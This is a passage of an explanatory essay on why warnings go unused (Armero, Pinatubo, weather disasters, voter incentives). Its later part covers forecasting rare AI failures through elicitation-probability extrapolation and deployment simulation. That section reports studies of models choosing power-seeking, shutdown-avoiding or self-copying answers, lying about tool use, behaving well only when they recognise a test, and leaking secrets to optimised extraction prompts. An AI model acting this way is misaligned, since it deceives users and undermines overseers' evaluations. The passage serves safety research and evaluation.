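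When estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a decision-maker can weight them by credibility. Suppose one group estimates 1% and another 20%, both seem equally credible, and the recoverable share is 0.1. A choice made now depends only on the average, 10.5%, which favours spending 5 on prevention. If the decision-maker could find out before onset which group is right, they would need to pay for prevention only half the time, and the average cost would fall to about 3. Finding out is therefore worth up to 2, as long as the answer comes before the failure.

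Disagreement between a developer and its regulator is harder to resolve by averaging, because the regulator can't see what the developer really believes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that this undermines a tax on expected harm, because two developers facing the same tax will release different products if one is more optimistic. They propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. The trial gives both sides the same evidence, but only about harms frequent enough to appear in it. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing it.

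## Why do good warnings go unused?

Waiting for a warning makes sense only if the people who receive it will act in time. On the night of 13 November 1985, a mudflow from the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed an estimated 22,000 people in the town of Armero. Five weeks earlier, geologists had finished a map that showed a mudflow covering the town. In 1991, people around Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines also had a warning, and tens of thousands of them left before a much larger eruption.

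### Armero, 1985

A US research team visited Colombia early in 1986 and reconstructed the events for the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991). The team relied heavily on interviews and could not verify every detail. Many of the people who knew most about the last hours in Armero had died.

Ruiz has an ice cap. When the volcano erupts, hot debris melts the ice, and the water picks up loose soil as it runs down the valleys, forming a fast mudflow called a lahar. In 1845, a lahar killed 1,000 people and crossed the ground where Armero was later built.

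Climbers began reporting earthquakes and gas plumes on the mountain in December 1984. A United Nations scientist came in March and recommended seismographs, a risk map, and a warning and evacuation plan. The first four seismographs arrived in July, and in August they recorded 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological institute, noted that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide. On 11 September a steam explosion sent debris 27 kilometres down one valley but injured nobody.

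INGEOMINAS completed the first version of its map on 7 October and a revised one on 10 November. Both showed mud covering all of Armero if the volcano erupted, and the institute put the chance of catastrophic mudflows in an eruption at 100%. The map circulated widely. According to the chapter *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, INGEOMINAS presented it to national agencies in mid-October, the emergency committee for the Tolima region reviewed it on 29 October, and copies hung in local civil defence offices.

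But the map did not convince everyone. Members of the Colombian Congress and officials in Armero thought the risk was lower than the geologists did, and some feared that people would panic if they heard how serious it was. The research team found no sign that the information campaign had frightened anyone. Civil defence volunteers visited the towns to explain the danger, but they knew little about mudflows.

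On 13 November a steam eruption began shortly after 3 p.m., and ash was falling on Armero by about 5 p.m. The regional head of INGEOMINAS advised officials to prepare for evacuation. At 5 p.m. the regional committee held a previously scheduled meeting. It named the towns that should get ready, including Armero, and asked the police to alert their stations. During the meeting the Red Cross reported that the abnormal conditions in northern Tolima had ended. People in Armero heard on the radio that they should stay calm and indoors, and a priest reassured worshippers at 6 p.m. mass.

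A severe storm arrived at about 7 p.m. and repeatedly cut off the electricity throughout the evening. By some accounts, the Red Cross in the regional capital radioed its Armero office at about 7:30 p.m. and ordered an evacuation. The research team found no reports of any systematic attempt to warn residents.

The main eruption started at 9:09 p.m. At about 9:45 p.m. civil defence officials in Murillo, a town nearer the summit, alerted the regional director, who could not reach Armero by radio. Other towns also sent messages that an "avalanche" was coming. The chapter *The Warning Period* reports that some people in Armero did speak to the outside by radio, but that the mayor reportedly expected the mud to move slowly and leave plenty of time. The first wave came around 11 p.m., and the deep mud followed a few minutes later.

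Nobody could have stopped the mudflow, which travelled 60 kilometres at an average of about 40 kilometres an hour, or saved the buildings in its path once it started moving. But many of the people there could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. The share of them who could still be saved therefore stayed high until about 10:30 p.m., then fell sharply.

Almost nothing could be done even in that window. Most residents were indoors or asleep, the power was failing, and the town had no agreed way to raise an alarm or tell people where to go. The committee planned to meet on 15 November, two days too late, to settle how local officials would pass on a warning. The research team also doubted that an evacuation order earlier that evening would have worked, because it would have sent people into darkness and rain for a vague reason.

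### What was different at Pinatubo

The Philippine volcanology institute, PHIVOLCS, set up seismometers when Mount Pinatubo showed signs of unrest in the spring of 1991, and scientists from the US Geological Survey (USGS) joined it. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that the team warned on 5 June that an eruption was likely within two weeks. A trickle of magma reached the surface on 7 June, and a large explosion on 12 June "ended all doubt". According to the USGS, officials and US military commanders had prepared evacuation plans and carried them out 48 hours before the eruption reached its climax on 15 June.

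The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that before the first big explosion, scientists could not tell how violent the eruption would be. Their best clue was the debris from an eruption about 600 years earlier.

The USGS credits the forecast with saving more than 5,000 lives and $250 million in property, while Live Science's *Pinatubo* puts the number of lives saved at 20,000 or more. Around 20,000 people lived in the area the eruption devastated, according to a volcanologist's slides on the website of AIST, a Japanese research institute. To reach the higher figure, one therefore has to assume that almost nobody there would have left without the warning.

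The evacuation also led to deaths. Rappler reports that PHIVOLCS counted 717 deaths, 353 of them from disease in the evacuation camps. Other counts are higher, but they also attribute hundreds of deaths to the camps.

The volcanoes themselves behaved differently. Pinatubo showed an unmistakable sign three days before its climax. Ruiz erupted catastrophically six hours after a steam eruption, at night and in a storm, and a similar steam eruption in September had not led to a larger one. Rick Hoblitt, a USGS scientist at Pinatubo, attributed a large part of the evacuation's success to the volcano's timing.

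Preparation differed too. Officials at Pinatubo had a plan to carry out when the scientists raised the alarm, and people better understood what they were fleeing. The team had shown officials and residents a video by the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft that showed volcanic flows and mudflows. Such a video could have helped the mayor of Armero. The director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, also staked his agency's credibility on the forecast. People had also learned from the disaster at Ruiz, after which the USGS set up its international volcano crisis team.

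Two cases can't show how much each difference mattered. A slower build-up at Ruiz might have left time for the meeting on 15 November, and Pinatubo's officials might also have failed if they'd had only six hours. But a plan made beforehand matters more when there is little warning of an eruption.

### Twelve weather disasters

Weather forecasts are unusually good, so weather disasters are a useful source of wider evidence. In *Learning from the past in moving to the future*, Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022) searched the international disaster database EM-DAT for weather and climate disasters from 2000 to mid-2022. They chose the six with the most deaths and the three with the highest damage. Those three were all storms in the United States and Puerto Rico, so they added the three costliest disasters elsewhere. They used published accounts of each disaster to assess four parts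 of the warning system, from knowledge of the risk to the ability to respond. These are much the same four parts that Pearson lists.

They report that forecasts existed before all twelve disasters, and that many of the worst effects came from failures of communication and response. India warned Myanmar's government before Cyclone Nargis killed 138,000 people there in 2008, but little of the warning reached the public. In 2013, the Philippine weather service warned of a storm surge two days before Typhoon Haiyan, but many residents did not know what a storm surge was. In northern India the same year, a state government received a forecast only 24 hours before the floods, then took more than 30 hours to issue its disaster alert.

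Somalia had the longest notice. Analysts predicted the 2010–11 drought and food shortages months in advance, and their warnings were received. But the two agencies best able to deliver food had already left the country, and those that remained faced legal risks and could not reach many people in need.

Warnings failed at more than one stage in the German floods of 2021. In an online survey, 29–35% of respondents had received no warning, and 46% of those who had received one did not know what to do. Only about 35–38% of all respondents, then, had a warning and knew how to respond to it. Most of those who were warned did not expect very severe flooding.

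Coughlan de Perez and colleagues conclude that more accurate forecasts alone would achieve little. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because they looked only at disasters. If nearly all extreme weather is forecast, nearly all weather disasters will have had a forecast too, including any that a better one would have prevented. Places where a forecast helped keep deaths low are missing from the list of deadliest disasters. Some of the twelve disasters also had forecasting problems. Thailand had no real-time flood warning system in 2011, and the Indian forecast did not specify which areas the rain would hit.

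The study also depends on other people's accounts. The database counts deaths differently for heatwaves than for storms, and it records higher damage in rich countries because buildings there are more expensive. The study shows convincingly that a good forecast is not enough, but it can't show what share of weather deaths better communication would prevent.

### What voters reward

Governments have to pay for shelters, sirens and flood defences long before any particular warning comes, and elections may discourage them from doing so. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines results from 3,141 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each vote.

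Their regression compares each county with itself across elections, after allowing for national swings. It also controls for damage and the county's previous vote, so that consistent support for the president's party isn't mistaken for a reward for relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

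Voters rewarded the government only for relief it paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, and not for relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Most preparedness money also goes to shared needs, so voters' apparent indifference to prevention may partly reflect a preference for personal payments.

The spending followed the votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. (The relief figure leaves out disaster loans.)

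Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in damage. They found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Nationally, 1% of the spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one four-year cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and future savings are worth less than present ones. Assuming 6% wear and 4% interest a year, the savings over all future cycles come to about $15.

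The $15 estimate is quite uncertain. The standard error of the 0.105% figure alone implies a range of about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, presumably including the most urgent ones, so an additional dollar would probably save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. The case for spending more still holds across most of the $3 to $27 range.

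In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute what the votes mean, noting that Healy and Malhotra measured election results and never asked people what they wanted. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. When asked which the government should prioritise, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention also had majority support among Republicans and people with little trust in government. Support for each option fell only slightly when respondents read arguments for the other. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical governors more for prevention than for relief. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed about as often as other measures.

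One of the three, Nicholas Short, concludes in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials are wrong to think voters won't reward prevention. The surveys don't quite support this, because respondents were told exactly what a governor had spent, whereas real voters may never hear about a strengthened levee. Voters can want prevention and still fail to reward it, which would fit both sets of results.

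Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research from 2022, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after disasters than about preparing for them. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise preparedness work, so voters hear even less about it. If this explanation is right, making preparedness more visible would help, for instance by publishing the damage a flood would have done without the defences. Telling voters that prevention is valuable would achieve little, because most of them already agree.

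### Predictable surprises and divided responsibility

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study how organisations make decisions, describe a similar problem in companies and governments. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), they define such a surprise as an event that catches people off guard even though they had all the information they needed to anticipate it. The leaders usually know that the problem exists and is getting worse. But fixing it requires a definite sacrifice now, and the benefit is that something bad doesn't happen later.

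Bazerman and Watkins attribute the delay to three kinds of cause. People are too optimistic and give too little weight to the future. Organisations scatter the relevant information among departments, so nobody sees all of it. And small groups that profit from the current situation lobby to keep it. Bazerman and Watkins use the September 11 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron as their main examples. The framework helps identify where a warning failed to lead to action, but someone has to judge, usually afterwards, that the information was sufficient.

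Fear of a false alarm adds to the delay. If no mud had come, people would have blamed the mayor of Armero for sending everyone out into the rain, but nobody would have noticed if he had done nothing. An official in this position will wait for a higher probability than the break-even formula gives for the town, because he bears much of the blame for a needless evacuation and only a small part of the loss from failing to order a necessary one.

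False alarms may also make the public less responsive, though the evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people, other things being equal. Dow and Cutter (1998), by contrast, interviewed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little effect on what people did for the second.

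The type of hazard may explain the difference. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and see it turn away, so the warning still seems reasonable. When no tornado follows a warning, they often see no sign that there was any danger. If this explanation is right, explaining afterwards why a warning was justified might preserve trust better than issuing fewer warnings.

Dividing responsibility makes it easier for each group to do its part without anyone making sure the whole job gets done. At Ruiz, a warning had to pass from observers on the mountain to geologists, then to civil defence, the regional committee, the police or Red Cross, local officials, and finally the residents. If each of the six handovers works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the warning gets through only 53% of the time. The committee could reasonably think it had done its duty by alerting the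 Red Cross and the police, but it was not clear who was supposed to wake the town.

### When the evidence comes too late

A good warning about a new technology may come only when it has become hard to act on. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

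The car was one of his examples. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. It could have redirected the technology easily, but it did not foresee smog or suburbs. Governments now know about both, but they would have to rebuild their cities to undo them.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct later, and keeping alternatives available so that mistakes are easier to fix. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. In terms of the cost-loss calculation, he wanted to keep the recoverable share high because nobody could know the probability of harm well enough. The same advice applies to an AI model that hospitals and banks are starting to depend on, because a fallback is easiest to arrange before they need it.

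The dilemma can also become an excuse. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but governments let its use spread for decades. They had heard the warnings, so ignorance doesn't explain the whole delay. Late control can also sometimes work. Countries agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, after industry had used them for half a century, and having substitutes made this much easier.

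### Was the warning really that clear?

All these explanations assume that people could have recognised the good warning at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter challenged this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why Japan's 1941 attack surprised the United States. American officials had many signs that an attack was coming, including decoded diplomatic messages, but they also had many that pointed elsewhere, such as to Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. In the week before the attack, the navy in Hawaii investigated seven reports of nearby submarines, all of them false.

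After a failure, investigators know which signals mattered and can connect them into a story, while everyone forgets the ones that led nowhere. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) reproduced part of this effect in experiments where people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and judged how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

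Wohlstetter's objection partly applies to Ruiz. Three out of four earthquake swarms like the one in August came without a large eruption. Geologists who climbed to the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. An evacuation could also have proved unnecessary. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe moved about 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for months, and it produced only steam explosions.

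To tell whether people neglected a good warning or the warning only looks good in hindsight, an inquiry needs to know about the warnings that no failure followed. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 dams fail, and that inspectors had warned about 9 of the 10. How strongly this suggests neglect depends on how many of the 990 dams that didn't fail they had also warned about.

| Sound dams with a warning | Failed dams with a warning | Chance of failure after a warning |
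|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 600 | 9 | 1.5% |

If repairs are worthwhile when a dam's chance of failure is above 5%, ignoring the inspectors was negligent above that threshold and defensible below it. An inquiry that looks only at failed dams can't tell which was the case, because it leaves out the dams that drew warnings but didn't fail. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues call for research that compares disasters with non-disasters, which would supply this evidence.

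Besides the probability, an inquiry needs dated records of what people believed, which precautions they considered, and what those precautions would have cost. It could then give independent experts the files as they stood the day before the disaster, mixed with files from similar cases where nothing happened, and ask which warnings they would have acted on. If the experts can't pick out the case that ended in disaster, the people in charge probably couldn't have either. But the claim that the danger was clear only in hindsight is a weak defence if the experts can pick it out, or if they would have taken the same cheap precaution in every case.

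Whether the warning at Armero justified action depends on the precaution. Evacuating the town in September could have meant months in camps, with a large chance that no eruption would come, so it is hard to call the decision not to evacuate negligent. But a siren that worked without mains power, a marked route uphill and a reliable radio link to observers upstream would have cost little compared with losing the town. Given a one-in-four chance of a large eruption, and near-certain mudflows if it came, these were worth having even though nobody could predict which night it would happen.

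## How well can rare AI failures be forecast?

At Nevado del Ruiz, geologists could estimate the chance of a large eruption from the records of other volcanoes. The developer of a new AI model has no such record for that model. The developer can test the model before release, but these tests easily miss a rare failure, just as a restricted trial does.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, or roughly e^(−1000p). That chance falls to 5% when 1000p is about 3, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. In general, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

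A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses, but the test can't distinguish that rate from zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. It treats the result as a first approximation because the formula assumes that uses are independent and that conditions stay the same. The number of failures also depends on whether "failure" means only a harmful reply or any reply that should have been a refusal.

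By the same rule, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, and a person or a program has to judge every reply. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computing power.

### Extrapolating from near misses

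A test that records only whether a model failed doesn't show how likely it was to fail. A model may refuse two harmful requests when tested, even though it would answer the first once in 100 tries and the second once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used such differences to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the AI company whose models they tested.

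Their basic measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query makes a model produce a specified unwanted behaviour. The simplest way to estimate it is to send the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. When the behaviour is a fixed sentence, it is quicker to multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each word in turn, which gives the exact probability of the whole sentence.

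Jones and colleagues then ask what happens when a model receives n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, which matters if someone can find the most dangerous prompt and send it repeatedly. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if every query looks safe. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

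To forecast the worst query among 100,000 from a test of 1,000, one has to know how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, which makes them easier to compare. For the highest scores, plotting the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score should give a nearly straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect this.

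In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000, the second highest the top 1 in 500, and so on. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b to the ten highest scores. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

log(1 ÷ n) = aQ + b

Since log(1 ÷ n) is −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. (The paper prints the last step with a minus sign in front of b, which must be a misprint because it doesn't follow from the line before.)

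Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to Q, so it multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the top query in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts in the table.

| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
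|---|---|---|
| Top in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| Top in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| Top in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| Top in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% (forecast) |
| Top in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% (forecast) |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for the top query in 100,000 would be 99% instead of 2%.

Small errors in the test grow as the line extends to rarer queries. If the test had measured 0.2% instead of 0.1% for the top query in 1,000, the forecast for the top query in 100,000 would be about 6%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

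### How accurate the extrapolations were

The main experiment concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries to draw out this information. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each query would produce a particular harmful sentence. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which has not been trained to act as an assistant.

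They compared the straight-line method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it relies mostly on typical queries. The straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), while the simpler method missed by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The straight-line forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give the developer false confidence, and the straight-line method's were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

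The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, although 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses were probably harmless, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny, and confusing one chance in a trillion with one in a billion changes no decision. The average error was below 0.02 when measured as a plain difference between probabilities.

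The method was more accurate in a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and checked whether they contained a key piece of information, rather than one exact sentence. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about when some query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

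Jones and colleagues also tested for power-seeking, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's parameters or other important information elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act in a role such as medical or sales assistant, then gave it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose that answer under any of the instructions. The straight-line forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and the simpler method's by 0.12.

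Forecasting matters most when none of the tested instructions has yet made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, so the advantage nearly disappeared. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues averaged over random groups of ten questions. The results are also weak evidence about power-seeking in practice, because a model's choice between two written options may poorly predict what it does with real tools.

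These forecasts extend at most about a thousandfold beyond the test. Jones and colleagues could check them only because they could also run the larger set. The same line can be extended to billions of queries, but they didn't check whether it stays straight that far.

They also suggest that after release, a provider could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and estimate how much longer a model can run before a failure becomes likely. That would give some warning, provided failures approach gradually.

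### When the test lacks the dangerous inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

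Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only a third of cases. The results may differ because Jones and colleagues' queries all came from one set of instructions and were probably similar. People send a chatbot much more varied prompts, including rare kinds that a small test is likely to miss.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. Chance variation among the top few scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the true pattern is curved, a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. If a rare and dangerous kind of input occurs in real use but not in the test, the forecast will be too low, perhaps by a great deal. No method of fitting the line can fix this when a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

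They therefore train the model itself to be more predictable. At each step they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents real use. They draw the line from the small set, measure how far it is from the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum used a fixed split and no safeguard, the forecast's average squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score.

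Their main test is a password game. The model's instructions contain a secret word that it must never reveal, and each user prompt is an attempt to extract it. A few prompts, 0.32% of the total, are especially effective because an algorithm has optimised them against the model. A test of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, whereas a set of 891 usually contains at least one.

Training for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error shrank about eightfold. Ordinary safety training, correcting the forecasts afterwards, and combining the two each cut the squared error by less than a factor of six. Both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so in this game, training for predictability improved the forecasts without sacrificing safety.

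The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on rare traps, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to perform well reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only when Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for training the agent to perform well. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

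The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. A more basic limit is that the training sets have to include some of the rare inputs, or similar ones. The method makes known kinds of failure easier to forecast from a small test, but it can't prepare a model for a kind of input nobody has thought of.

### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI has compared predicted failure rates with the rates observed after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, the same grader checked real conversations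 with the new model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

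| Misbehaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming that the rate would stay the same would have been off by a factor of three.

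The simulation gave a better forecast than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these kinds, but nobody knows before release which they will be.

The simulation was much better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether the rate would rise or fall. The usual tests use prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods gave a prediction, the simulation was right 12 times and the usual tests were right 7 times.

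The timing slightly weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. By then people were already using the model, although nobody on the team had looked at the results. The original forecasts didn't beat the simple assumption either.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Even when they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model, some of the rates were wrong. They estimate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main fault, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

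Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 99–100% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from either real or simulated conversations. Ordinary tests would give misleading results for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A separate post by OpenAI reports that WildChat prompts also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, so an auditor without private data could have found it.

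These checks cover fairly common failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. Jones and colleagues can forecast rarer failures, but they checked their forecasts only against simulated queries. The best evidence from real use therefore covers failures that matter less than the ones people most want to forecast.

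Researchers are trying to narrow this gap by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If a test makes a dangerous kind of conversation 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, each failure it finds counts as one thousandth of a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within replies. The method pauses partway through and uses the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished replies seem to be heading towards a failure, then gives those more of the remaining samples.

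Such methods produce many failures on purpose. This is harmless when the failure is an offensive word, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This danger is one reason to keep working on extrapolation, even though it is less reliable.

### What the forecasts miss

Every method so far assumes that future inputs will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose one input in a million is of an unusual kind that makes a model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing that kind, but a billion uses would produce about 500 failures from it. New tools, news events and more capable models also change what people ask for. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest type of attack in the password game, the squared error of the ordinary forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

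People who want a model to fail will also look for inputs that make it fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed, and once an attack works, other people can copy it. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt.

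OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to this problem. It reports tests in which automated attackers change their approach after each reply, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt within a set budget. These tests show how well the model resists those attackers, but a more inventive attacker could still do better.

Agents are also harder to forecast because they take many actions in a row. If each action has a 0.01% chance of going seriously wrong, a task of 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one serious failure. This assumes the actions are independent, but one mistake can change the files and permissions that later actions depend on. Williams and colleagues graded one reply at a time. Early experiments suggested that simulating several replies wouldn't improve forecasts for ordinary chats, but this may not hold for an agent that works for days.

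Simulating an agent is also harder, because an unreleased model with access to live systems may do the damage during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses. When another model had to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation is therefore realistic in the short run, but it becomes less reliable as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's.

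For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. By the rule of three, any kind of failure that never appeared in those tasks could still occur in up to about 1 task in 18,000. OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

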